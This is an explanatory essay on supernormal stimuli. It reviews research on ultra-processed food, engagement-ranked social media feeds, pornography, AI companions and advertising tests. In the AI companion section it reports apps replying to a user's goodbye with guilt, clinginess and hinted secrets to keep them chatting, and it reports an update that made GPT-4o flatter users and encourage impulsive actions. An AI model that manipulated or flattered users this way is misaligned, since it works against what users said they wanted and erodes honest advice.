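Together these results fit a failure of fullness signals better than they fit an irresistible taste. Stomach stretching and chewing time are proxies for calories that worked reasonably well when most food was wet and fibrous, but they work less well on dry, soft food. In the Dutch trial, people stopped eating at the same level of fullness but after different numbers of calories. *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* (Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes, 2026) also cites the equal pleasantness ratings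 as evidence against a hyperpalatability effect. It adds that how good a food tastes depends on the eater's culture, age and health, so it can't be a fixed property of the food.

*Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* (Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed 1,680 meals from Hall's first trial, excluding snacks and drinks, and its figures allow an estimate of how badly the signals fail. The average unprocessed meal weighed 666 grams and supplied 719 calories, while the average ultra-processed meal weighed 424 grams and supplied 830. To hold calories at 719 on the denser food, people would have had to eat 45% less by weight. They ate 36% less, about four-fifths of the necessary reduction, and the shortfall was large enough to matter when repeated at every meal.

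Whether ultra-processed food is a supernormal stimulus depends on which response is measured. People ate more calories of it than of less processed food, but fewer grams, and they liked the two about equally. The red rod was easier to judge because the gull chicks' response was measured only by counting pecks.

### Do people choose well from plain food?

Brunstrom and colleagues draw a more flattering conclusion from the same meals. On the unprocessed diet, people left pasta, cream and steak on their plates while eating large helpings of fruit and vegetables, some over 500 grams. The researchers credit them with "nutritional intelligence" and hypothesize that people seek vitamins and minerals as well as calories. In unprocessed meals, the vitamins are mostly in bulky, watery foods, so getting enough of them leaves less room for calories. In ultra-processed meals, the same foods supply both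 vitamins and calories. The richest sources of vitamin A were French toast sticks and pancakes on the ultra-processed menu, and carrots and spinach on the unprocessed one.

If this is right, Yudkowsky and Grognor were too quick to say that human taste ignores micronutrients. It would also mean that fortification, a public health measure, removes a natural limit on how much people eat.

A second part of the account is how evenly a meal mixes fat and carbohydrate. Brunstrom and colleagues score this as 1 − |2x − 1|, where x is carbohydrate's share of the calories from the two. A meal with 300 calories of carbohydrate and 100 of fat has x = 0.75 and scores 0.5, and an even split scores 1. People tended to combine foods into evenly mixed meals, and they ate more calories when the mix was more even. Ultra-processed dinners averaged 0.82 and unprocessed dinners 0.72. In a statistical model, the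 mix and the share of calories from very light foods together accounted for 88% of the difference in calories between the diets' meals.

The vitamin hypothesis warrants caution. Brunstrom and colleagues devised the analysis after the trial and acknowledge that it provides no direct evidence about mechanisms. They also attribute the lower calorie density of the unprocessed meals to people's choices, but the kitchen served those meals at 1.06 calories per gram and people ate them at 1.08, so their choices did not lower the density. People finished 99% of the blueberries and only 25% of the side salad, which fits a preference for blueberries at least as well as a search for vitamins. The reanalysis does show that people didn't simply choose the most calorie-dense food available.

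### Objections to the trials

The trial had only twenty participants, who may not represent everyone. But it compared each person's intake on the two diets, so differences between people could not have produced the result, and later trials with other participants also found differences in intake or weight. Rutigliani and colleagues raise a stronger objection, that the trial was too short. Intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 calories each day, and they calculate that the gap between the diets would have closed within two more weeks.

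Hall and colleagues had compared the final week of each diet and still found a gap of 459 calories a day. Intake on the unprocessed diet was also drifting down, by about 8 calories a day, though this could be due to chance. If both trends continued, the gap would take about three weeks to close, but two weeks of data are too few for a reliable projection. The gap held steady for two weeks in the Dutch trial, but no ward trial has run long enough to show whether it lasts.

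Hall's participants switched diets without a break, so the first diet could also have affected how they ate on the second. Sciarrillo, Guo and colleagues (2023), a team that included Hall, tested for this in *Diet order affects energy balance in randomized crossover feeding studies*. They found no order effect in the ultra-processed trial but a large one in a similar trial of low-carbohydrate and low-fat diets, where people who started on low carbohydrate ate 922 fewer calories a day over the four weeks. Order effects are therefore a reasonable concern with this design, and because the ultra-processed trial had only ten people in each order, a modest one could have gone undetected.

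In UPDATE, people lost less weight on whichever diet came second, even with a four-week break between the two. Dicken and colleagues attribute this partly to people following the diets less closely over time. When they compared only the first diet each person ate, the difference in weight loss grew from about 1 percentage point to 1.86.

Louie objects that the diets always differ in more than processing. Hall's participants might get ravioli on one diet and baked cod on the other. In a Japanese trial, nine men ate 813 more calories a day on ultra-processed food, but the diets also differed widely in fibre. Hall accepts that the first trial could not show that processing itself was the cause, so he designed the four-diet trial. Louie also wants researchers to use "overeating" only when people gain weight. By that definition, people overate in Hall's first trial but not in UPDATE, where participants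 lost weight on both diets.

The hardest limitation to remove is the lack of ordinary food choice. People on a ward don't shop for food, pay for it or see it advertised. In Hall's first trial, the ingredients for the unprocessed meals cost about 40% more, which would matter at home. Removing price and marketing helps isolate the effect of the food, but it means the trials can't measure how much either contributes to what people normally eat.

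UPDATE was closer to daily life because people opened branded packages in their own kitchens. Ten people withdrew while on the minimally processed diet and none while on the ultra-processed one. Participants also rated the minimally processed diet lower for flavour and for delivery and preparation. Taste and convenience may affect which diet people stick with more than they affect how much people eat at a meal.

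## How do social media feeds and like counts act on social drives?

A social media company can show every user a different selection of posts and revise it after each visit, whereas a food company has to settle on recipes that suit most of its customers. It also gives every user a running count of other people's approval. People post sooner when likes come faster, and they express slightly more outrage when outrage earns likes. On Twitter (now X), the ranking algorithm favoured angry political posts, and users valued the political posts it selected less than those in a chronological feed. Experiments that changed people's feeds had small effects or none on their political attitudes.

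### Drives that evolved in small groups

Feeds act on several social drives. People want approval, which in a small group brought help and allies. They want status and watch the people who have it. They enjoy gossip, which helps them learn whom to trust. They are quick to notice threats, because overlooking a real danger usually harmed their ancestors more than a false alarm did. They also feel outrage at wrongdoers, which leads them to punish misconduct and helps groups cooperate, as Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) explain in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*.

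Small groups satisfied these drives but also limited them. People could win approval only from those who lived nearby, and they could gossip only as long as there was local news. Anyone who accused a neighbour risked retaliation and had to go on living beside them. Most research on outrage is based on small groups, and Brady and colleagues point out that online networks constrain behaviour very differently.

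Social media can expose people to extreme misconduct that they would almost never meet in a small group, simply because platforms have so many users. Suppose that in any week one person in 1,000 does something outrageous. A group of 150 will get through most weeks without an incident, but a platform with 100 million users will have 100,000 offenders, and everyone can read about the worst of them. *Morality in the anthropocene* reports that immoral acts people learn about online provoke more outrage than acts they witness in person, and compares extreme moral content to a supernormal stimulus. Unlike the dummies Tinbergen had to build, this content can show real misconduct.

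*Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* proposes, as a hypothesis for future experiments to test, that a few people who strongly condemn someone online can draw in others until the punishment goes beyond a useful level.

### How a feed ranks posts

Engagement ranking orders content by its predicted clicks, viewing time, likes and replies. Twitter published its formula in 2023, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*. Models trained on past behaviour predict how likely a user is to take each of several actions on a post. The algorithm multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first.

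X has since published newer code. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author read the code with help from AI, describes roughly these steps:

1. The system gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from the rest of the platform.
2. A model makes about sixty predictions for each post, such as the chance that this user will like, reply to or report it.
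3. The system multiplies each prediction by its weight and adds up the results.
4. It adjusts the scores, for example by marking down repeated posts from one author, then selects 50 posts and shows 35.
5. The user's responses become part of the history behind the next predictions.

In that version a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a report −234. Reports are so rare that they would hardly affect the ranking without a large weight. A 0.1% chance of a report subtracts 0.234 from the score, about as much as a 47% chance of a like adds. The company can change these weights whenever it wants. In the 2023 formula, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets and a like as half a retweet, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. That made a reply worth 54 likes, compared with 10 in the newer code.

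A made-up example shows how such a formula can put the least valued post first. Suppose a like has a weight of 1, a share 4 and a reply 10. The last column shows how the user would rate each post if asked.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a share | Chance of a reply | Score | User's rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's baby photo | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0.30 + 0 + 0.20 = 0.50 | 9 |
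| A guide to a new local tax | 12% | 3% | 1% | 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.34 | 7 |
| An insult to people like the user | 4% | 2% | 8% | 0.04 + 0.08 + 0.80 = 0.92 | 2 |

The insult ranks first because the user is likely to argue with it. If the company cut the weight on replies to below 3, the photo would rank first, and below about 1.7 the insult would rank last. The company could also count complaints against a post. If the user has a 1% chance of clicking "not interested" on the insult, and that click has a weight of −50, the insult's score drops to 0.42, which puts it below the photo but still above the tax guide.

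A post's position in a feed matters because people respond mostly to what they see first. On a Bluesky feed that recommends academic papers, users were four times as likely to like a post in first place as one that never rose above fifth, according to *Paper Skygest* (2026). Some of that gap may exist because the top posts suit the user better. But a ranking model trained on likes can overestimate users' interest in the top posts unless its developers correct for position.

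Users' responses also change what the feed shows them next. In the TikTok audit *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an account that watched videos on a topic received more of them than an account that signalled a lack of interest. This feedback can magnify small changes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a campaign on a video platform that altered at most one in 400 of the videos each user received. Total use rose by about 2% that week and night-time use by nearly 15%, because the recommender system adapted to the change.

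### Finding what works without understanding it

A feed can act on these drives without its engineers knowing anything about approval or outrage. According to xAI's *X algorithm*, the documentation for the code X released in January 2026, the company had removed every hand-engineered feature and relied instead on a model that predicts engagement. If a user replies to posts about a rival group, the model can learn to rank such posts higher for that user. Brady and colleagues likewise note that a company aiming for engagement can amplify outrage unintentionally, because outrage attracts so much engagement.

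The ranking algorithm's search resembles the natural selection that shaped the cuckoo's begging call, except that people choose what the algorithm searches for. In the code JOPR describes, the weight on replies rises from 5 to 20 for original posts when the user and the author follow each other. Someone at X decided to favour conversations between people who know each other. The model then finds the posts most likely to start those conversations, whether friendly questions or provocations.

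### What likes add to approval

In conversation, people judge approval from faces and tone of voice. Likes turn approval into a public number, so users can compare one of their posts with another, or with other people's posts. Likes can arrive at any hour, and nobody knows in advance how many a post will get.

Social media is usually compared to a slot machine, which pays out after an unpredictable number of plays. Psychologists call this a variable-ratio schedule. Laboratory animals on such a schedule respond quickly and steadily, and they keep responding long after the rewards stop, because they are used to long runs without one. Checking a phone for likes is closer to a variable-interval schedule, in which rewards become available at unpredictable times, so checking twice as often doesn't produce twice as many likes. Animals on variable-interval schedules also respond steadily, but more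 slowly.

In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) tested whether people learn from likes the way animals learn from food. They analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums (men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening). Their model treats posting like an animal's pressing a lever for food. Frequent posting takes effort, but waiting means missing likes, so the model predicts that people will post sooner when likes come faster.

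A simplified version shows why. Let t be the number of days between posts, C the sensitivity to effort and R the average number of likes per day. The total cost of effort and waiting is

C/t + R × t

and it is lowest when t = √(C/R). With C = 40 and R = 10, the best gap is two days. If likes come four times as fast, the best gap falls to one day.

On Instagram, people waited about 18% less time between posts when their recent rate of likes was high than when it was low, a difference of around eight hours. On the forums, the differences were 8%, 16% and 18%. A 1% rise in the rate of likes shortened the gap on Instagram by 0.34%, somewhat less than the 0.5% the simplified formula predicts. The full model fitted about 70% of Instagram users better than a model without learning, so a sizeable minority showed little sign of responding to likes. People with many followers seemed to get less out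 of each like.

Popular posts might also coincide with busy periods in a person's life, so Lindström and colleagues ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes, to an audience they believed was real. They received 0 to 9 likes per post in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, and took about 11% longer to post when they received fewer likes. This is good evidence that approval affects posting. But likes varied randomly in both halves, so the experiment can't show whether unpredictable likes hold people's attention better than predictable ones, as the slot machine comparison suggests.

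It also doesn't show that likes are supernormal stimuli. That would require comparing them with approval in person, and a like may well mean less to someone than a friend's smile. The pull of likes may come from how easily people can get a lot of them, as with ultra-processed food.

### Outrage that earns likes

Brady and colleagues asked whether likes also change what people say. They trained a classifier to recognize moral outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. When likes and shares for a user's outrage doubled, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day. The researchers adjusted this estimate for how often users tweeted, how many followers they had and how much feedback their other tweets received. The effect was smaller among people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their audience liked.

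In a follow-up experiment, 120 people scrolled through a simulated feed and then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. Their task was to collect as many likes as possible, and outraged tweets earned more on average. Among people whose feed had contained only neutral tweets, the odds of choosing outrage rose by about 10% with each choice. People whose feed had been full of outrage mostly chose it from the start, so they had less to learn from the likes.

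In a second experiment with another 120 people, one group was rewarded with likes for neutral tweets and the other for outraged tweets. People learned to post neutral tweets at least as readily as outraged ones. People therefore learn to post whatever their audience rewards, outraged or not, and on Twitter outrage tends to get more likes and shares. Participants in both experiments were told to maximize likes, so the results show that people can learn from likes, but not how much they care about them in daily life.

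### Do users value what ranking promotes?

People may choose to follow angry accounts, so a correlation between anger and engagement doesn't show that an algorithm is exploiting them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) separated the algorithm's effect from users' choices of accounts in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw all these tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

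The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. On a bell curve, a typical tweet chosen by the algorithm would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. The algorithm's selections were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Readers reported feeling angrier after reading them, but also slightly happier.

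Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. So, at least for political posts, the tweets that kept people on Twitter differed from the ones they said they wanted to see.

Later work on X had similar results. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 users about their values and compared the answers with the users' feeds. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to appear prominently in the algorithmic feed. People engaged more with content they disagreed with, and the algorithm treated their replies as interest.

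Ranking by what users say they want would not remove all the hostility. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by users' own ratings, anger and partisanship fell, mostly because tweets from the other political side disappeared. The share of tweets attacking that side stayed about the same. The reordering drew on only about twenty tweets per user, so a larger pool might have included civil posts from opponents that users would have welcomed.

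Anger doesn't always attract engagement. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) found that negative news posts on Facebook received less engagement than other news posts in six countries. *From Detection to Characterization* (2026), a study of ragebait on Japanese X, found that ragebait had only a slight advantage in reposts but a clear one in replies and quotes. If provocative posts mainly draw arguments, how far they spread depends heavily on how much weight a company gives replies.

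### What happens when the feed changes?

The optimistic view is that ranking mostly finds what interests people. Users' slight overall preference for the algorithm's tweets supports this view, as does YouTube research cited by Milli and colleagues, which found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and outside links instead of recommendations. In a large study during the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users from ranked to chronological feeds. These users spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarization.

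Three newer experiments complicate that result. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid people to use the algorithmic or the chronological feed. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings, which raised constructive posts, replaced political ones or added reliable news.

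| Experiment | Participants | Attitudes | Use of the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 on X, ten days | Feelings toward the other party 2.1 degrees warmer with fewer hostile posts, 2.5 degrees colder with more | No significant change |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm switched on | 1,206 on X, seven weeks | More conservative by 0.12 standard deviations, no change in polarization | Engagement up by 0.14 standard deviations |
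| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm switched off | 3,759 on X, seven weeks | No significant change | No significant change |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 on Facebook, Reddit and X, six months | Gap between feelings toward own and other party 1.5 degrees smaller | Minutes a day down by 0.37 on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, up by 0.32 on X |

The degrees are on a scale of 0 to 100, so the effects are small. Piccardi and colleagues also found that people felt about 5 points (out of 100) less angry while scrolling through a feed with fewer hostile posts, but the difference had faded by the end of the experiment.

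The contrast between switching the algorithm on and off suggests an explanation for Meta's result. People who switched it on began following more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. Someone who switches the algorithm off keeps the accounts it led them to follow, so their chronological feed still reflects its influence. People who had originally chosen a chronological feed may also differ from everyone else in ways the survey did not measure.

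Political attitudes are an indirect test of whether feeds exploit social drives, because a feed could take up hours of someone's time without changing their views on immigration. The fall in use on Facebook and Instagram is more relevant, but people would use a feed less if they felt less compelled to check it or if it just became less interesting. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to ask users what they value, and users don't always prefer gentler feeds. Stray and colleagues found that their alternative rankings made people's reported experience of the platforms slightly worse, mainly when the rankings added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

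Their result for X also suggests that companies do not yet hold attention as well as they could. Changing the ranking increased the time people spent on X, which should not have happened if the existing ranking already maximized it. X may be optimizing for something other than time on desktop computers, such as replies, or its algorithm may not yet select the posts that hold people longest.

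## Do pornography and AI companions substitute for partners and friends?

Unlike a social media feed, which still connects people to other people, pornography and AI companions can temporarily take another person's place. This raises the worry that they satisfy a drive well enough for people to neglect partners and friends. Surveys on pornography conflict, and they don't show that it explains why people now have sex less often. The evidence on chatbots is better because it includes randomized trials. Talking to a chatbot can lift people's mood, but in a direct comparison it did less for loneliness than texting a stranger. People who gave up AI for two weeks spent more time with others.

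### Exaggerated bodies

According to the supernormal-stimulus account, pornography exaggerates the bodily features people evolved to find attractive and supplies an endless series of new partners.

People prefer some exaggeration. Marković and Bulut (2017), in *Attractiveness of the female body*, showed 456 people computer-generated women with a range of waist-to-hip ratios, breast sizes and buttock sizes. Participants picked the version they found most attractive and the one they thought was average. For both men and women, the versions picked as most attractive had narrower waists relative to the hips, and larger breasts and buttocks, than those picked as average.

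People prefer exaggerated proportions only up to a point. In *Tendencies Toward Supernormality/Subnormality in Generating Attractive and Unattractive Female and Male Avatars* (Marković and Bulut, 2023), 101 people adjusted six body parts on male and female figures. The figures they made to be most attractive were moderately exaggerated, while the least attractive ones mostly had extreme proportions. This looks more like peak shift than like gulls' preference for giant eggs. The preference also depends on the feature and on what people are asked to rate. In *Stereotypical and Actual Associations of Breast Size with Mating-Relevant Traits*, judges rated large breasts about as attractive as average ones, and somewhat higher only for sexual attractiveness.

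These studies used drawn or animated figures, which artists can exaggerate freely. A researcher interviewed by PsyPost (2016) found that women in comics and video games have impossibly small waists. Most pornography shows real people, so it can exaggerate bodies only as far as casting, surgery and editing allow. The case for calling it supernormal therefore depends more on novelty than on exaggerated bodies.

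### New partners on demand

In many species, a male that has lost interest in one mate becomes interested again when a new one appears. Biologists call this the Coolidge effect. Something similar happens when people watch erotic films. In *Changes in the magnitude of the eyeblink startle response* (2000), men watched the same film segment repeatedly while bursts of loud noise made them blink. As the segment became familiar, they reported less absorption, their arousal fell and they blinked harder at the noise. A new segment reversed all three changes.

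*The habituation of sexual responses in men and women* reports that genital response declined similarly in 38 men and 38 women, although its hypothesis was that women's would decline less. This counts against explaining the decline purely by the benefit males get from additional mates. The decline may be closer to the sensory-specific satiety that people show with food.

The decline in arousal may also be short-lived. When 24 men watched matched erotic material in five sessions at least a day apart, their arousal did not decline from one session to the next. Novelty can therefore help explain why someone keeps clicking during one sitting, but this is not evidence that a long-term partner becomes less attractive.

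A 2012 TEDx talk popularized that second, stronger claim, that pornography's unending novelty dulls men's response to real partners. Sculley and Watkins (2022) tested part of it in *The Great Porn Experiment V2.0*. In their laboratory experiment, 123 heterosexual men rated photographs of women's faces and bodies, watched a one-minute slideshow, and then rated the same photographs again along with some new ones. Every group's slideshow showed the same actresses, who were clothed, nude or having sex depending on the group.

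The type of slideshow did not detectably affect how much the men's ratings of the familiar women changed. On another measure, heterosexual men favoured new women over familiar ones more after pornography than after the clothed pictures. These mixed results come from ratings of strangers in photographs, and a man's feelings about his partner depend on much more than having seen her before.

These experiments show that a new film arouses people more than a familiar one, but none of them compared pornography with sex. To be a supernormal stimulus, pornography would have to draw a stronger response than a willing partner does. It might instead attract people mainly because it is free, private and always available.

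### Does pornography displace sex and relationships?

In most of the surveys that Sculley and Watkins review, people who watch more pornography report more sexual activity and more partners. If pornography replaced sex, they should have less sex, other things being equal. The association probably arises in part because people with a stronger sex drive seek both pornography and sex. Sexual frequency has declined over time, but in large representative surveys pornography use does not account for the decline, and the decline was greater among people who abstain from pornography.

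In a longitudinal study of a representative sample of American couples, pornography use predicted lower later marital quality for men but higher quality for women. One possible reason is that men mostly use it alone, where it could substitute for a partner, while women mostly use it as part of sex with a partner. Longitudinal data don't rule out every other explanation, however, since a man may turn to pornography because his marriage has begun to go wrong.

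A stronger test would compare places that got broadband early with similar places that got it late. But broadband brought online dating, games and remote work as well as pornography, and any of these could affect how often people marry or have children. Birth rates are an especially indirect measure because contraception lets couples have plenty of sex and few children, so falling birth rates alone are weak evidence about the effects of pornography.

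### Companions that resist goodbyes

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer conversation with an artificial friend or lover that answers at once, usually agrees and never gets tired. Some users become attached. When Replika removed erotic roleplay, users described something like grief. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) applies the idea of exaggeration to the drives to seek comfort from someone close and to look after others.

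Many people get company from ordinary chatbots instead. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 33% of 2,028 British adults surveyed had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, though only 4% did so daily.

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so most of them profit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion before saying goodbye, 200 times on each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye tried to keep the user from leaving, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz.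 Some appealed to guilt, and others hinted at a secret or described grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, Flourish, a well-being app that operates as a public benefit corporation, never tried to keep the user from leaving.

The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with a custom-built companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The table shows their average behaviour after the companion replied.

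| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 | 0.2 |
| Says it needs the user and begs them to stay | 42 | 0.9 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 55 | 1.5 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell them | 98 | 3.6 |

People stayed longer without enjoying it more. Curiosity explained why the hinted secret kept them talking. In the other groups, many of the extra messages came from people who were angry and told the chatbot off. Guilt did not explain why people stayed, though it might matter more to someone who has talked to the same companion for a year. In a sample of those who wrote back, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

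These replies worked against what users had just said they wanted, which makes them a more plausible example of exploitation than a friendly tone is. But the audit can't show that a company designed them. Users create many of the characters on some apps, and a language model could have learned clingy dialogue from fiction. The replies may also be bad for business, since De Freitas and colleagues found in a later experiment that the tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and criticize it to others.

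### Do chatbots relieve loneliness?

They can, at least for a short time. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people chatted with a companion every day for a week, and chatting lowered their average loneliness score by about 7.6 points, from 36.6 before a chat. They got more relief than they had expected. In a six-week trial with 486 undergraduates, students with access to the chatbot Flourish also reported less loneliness and more belonging than students on a waiting list. That comparison is weak, though, because it can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of joining any supportive programme.

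*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial by researchers at OpenAI and MIT, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so either change could have had another cause, such as the season.

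People who used the chatbot more each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjustment for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so some may have used it more because they were having a bad month. The differences were also small, and loneliness at the end depended mostly on loneliness at the start. The random assignments had more mixed effects. At equal usage, people with a voice chatbot were slightly less lonely than people who typed, but this advantage faded with heavy use. People assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but less dependent on the chatbot.

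UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-year students spent two weeks either texting another student they didn't know, chatting with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. In the researchers' main comparison, only the students who texted a person became less lonely. According to 404 Media, loneliness fell by about 2% in both the chatbot and journal groups.

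Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did and improved students' mood, so a lack of warmth doesn't explain the result. Students were more likely to return care to a person than to Sam, and the researchers suspect that people need to give support as well as receive it. If so, Sam was a poor target for the caregiving drive. But university students have plenty of potential friends nearby, and the researchers allow that a companion might do more for an isolated elderly person. Sam also ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model by current standards.

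People's feelings about a warm chatbot change as they keep using it. Kirk and colleagues made five versions of one model, from cold to very warm, by directly adjusting its internal activity. About 2,000 people talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. Appeal peaked at moderate warmth, much as it did with exaggerated bodies. People initially rated the warmer versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the colder ones, but the gap shrank to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. Even so, people with the warmer versions were sadder when conversations ended and keener to seek AI companionship in future. Warmth did not detectably improve their emotional or social health. A smaller trial, Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), likewise found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships after 21 days, and participants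 found word games more habit-forming than the companion.

In the newest trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. That group also met people in person more often, by 0.18 standard deviations. The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after the group regained access to AI, though only 442 people were still responding by then.

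Most of these users had wanted help with tasks rather than company. Without ChatGPT, some asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would have typed. A chatbot can therefore displace human contact without acting as a friend, because asking it is easier than asking a person. Participants knew they were giving up AI, which may have prompted them to notice or seek out company. Their general well-being did not measurably change.

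Year-long surveys also link chatbot use to loneliness. One, by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, followed about 2,000 adults in four countries (Association for Psychological Science, *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*). *Living with AI Companions* (2026) finds that sustained AI companionship predicts less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. These surveys can't rule out that people turn to chatbots when their friendships are already fading.

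### How training on approval produced flattery

Developers train chatbots partly on people's reactions to single replies. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warmth became less appealing over time, which suggests that these reactions overstate how much people will like a warm style after a month. Training on these reactions can also reward agreement at the expense of honesty.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 8 out of 10 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If w is the weight on approval, training favours the reply with the higher value of

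(1 − w) × quality + w × approval

When w is 0.2, honesty scores 7.4 and flattery scores 6.6. If one change to the training raises w to 0.3, honesty still leads, 7.1 to 6.9. If a second change raises w to 0.4, flattery leads, 7.2 to 6.8. Each change looks harmless alone, but together they reverse the result.

Something like this happened to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update added a reward signal (a score the model is trained to increase) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model praised users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

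OpenAI did not catch the problem before release. Its automated evaluations looked good, and in an A/B test, which compares versions on randomly chosen users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured flattery, and the company relied on the evaluations and the A/B test. It finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, staff had concluded from early usage and internal signals that something was wrong. They changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In an earlier statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

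As with outrage in feeds, engineers didn't have to intend this result. Training rewarded approval, and flattery was one way to win it. OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery before each release and to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

It is harder to establish whether later models flatter users less. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behavior, and the average score rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was more than halfway from neutral to the level of warmth that people in their trial found most appealing. But warm replies can still contradict the user, so this trend doesn't measure flattery.

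### Why people accept some substitutes and refuse others

People seem to accept substitutes more readily for food than for those they love. Someone who wants sweetness may be content with a sweetener, but few parents would trade a child for a robot that aroused the same tenderness, because they want the child to exist and do well as well as to feel that tenderness. Friendship similarly requires a real other person. The psychologist Nicholas Epley told Fortune (2026) that chatbots don't give people the sense of being known by someone, because "there's nothing there".

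Most people in Kirk and colleagues' survey had not used AI for company in the past year, and those in the trial still saw their chatbot as more of a tool than a friend. But after talking to the warmer versions, people placed the chatbot about 14 points closer to "friend" on a 100-point scale than people who had talked to the colder ones.

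## How much better have companies become at finding what persuades people?

The A/B test that favoured the flattering version of GPT-4o continued a practice of commercial testing that is at least a century old. In the 1920s, an advertiser might spend months and thousands of dollars comparing a handful of ideas. Large websites now run more than 10,000 tests a year, and ranking systems choose among tens of millions of advertisements for each viewer. It is harder to judge how much persuasion itself has improved, because nobody measured how persuasive the average advertisement was in 1923. Most tested ideas still fail, and most advertisements change few people's behaviour, but companies can keep the small gains they find and build on them.

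### Coupons, letters and test towns

The American copywriter Claude Hopkins described the early methods in *Scientific Advertising* (1923). Each advertisement carried a coupon for a sample or booklet, and a code on the coupon identified the advertisement, so the advertiser could work out what each reply had cost. One advertisement for a five-dollar product drew replies at 85 cents each. A second writer submitted one he thought better, and its replies cost $14.20 each. A third writer's version drew replies at 41 cents each for two years. Hopkins warned that some advertisements attract people who never buy, so he judged results by the cost per customer.

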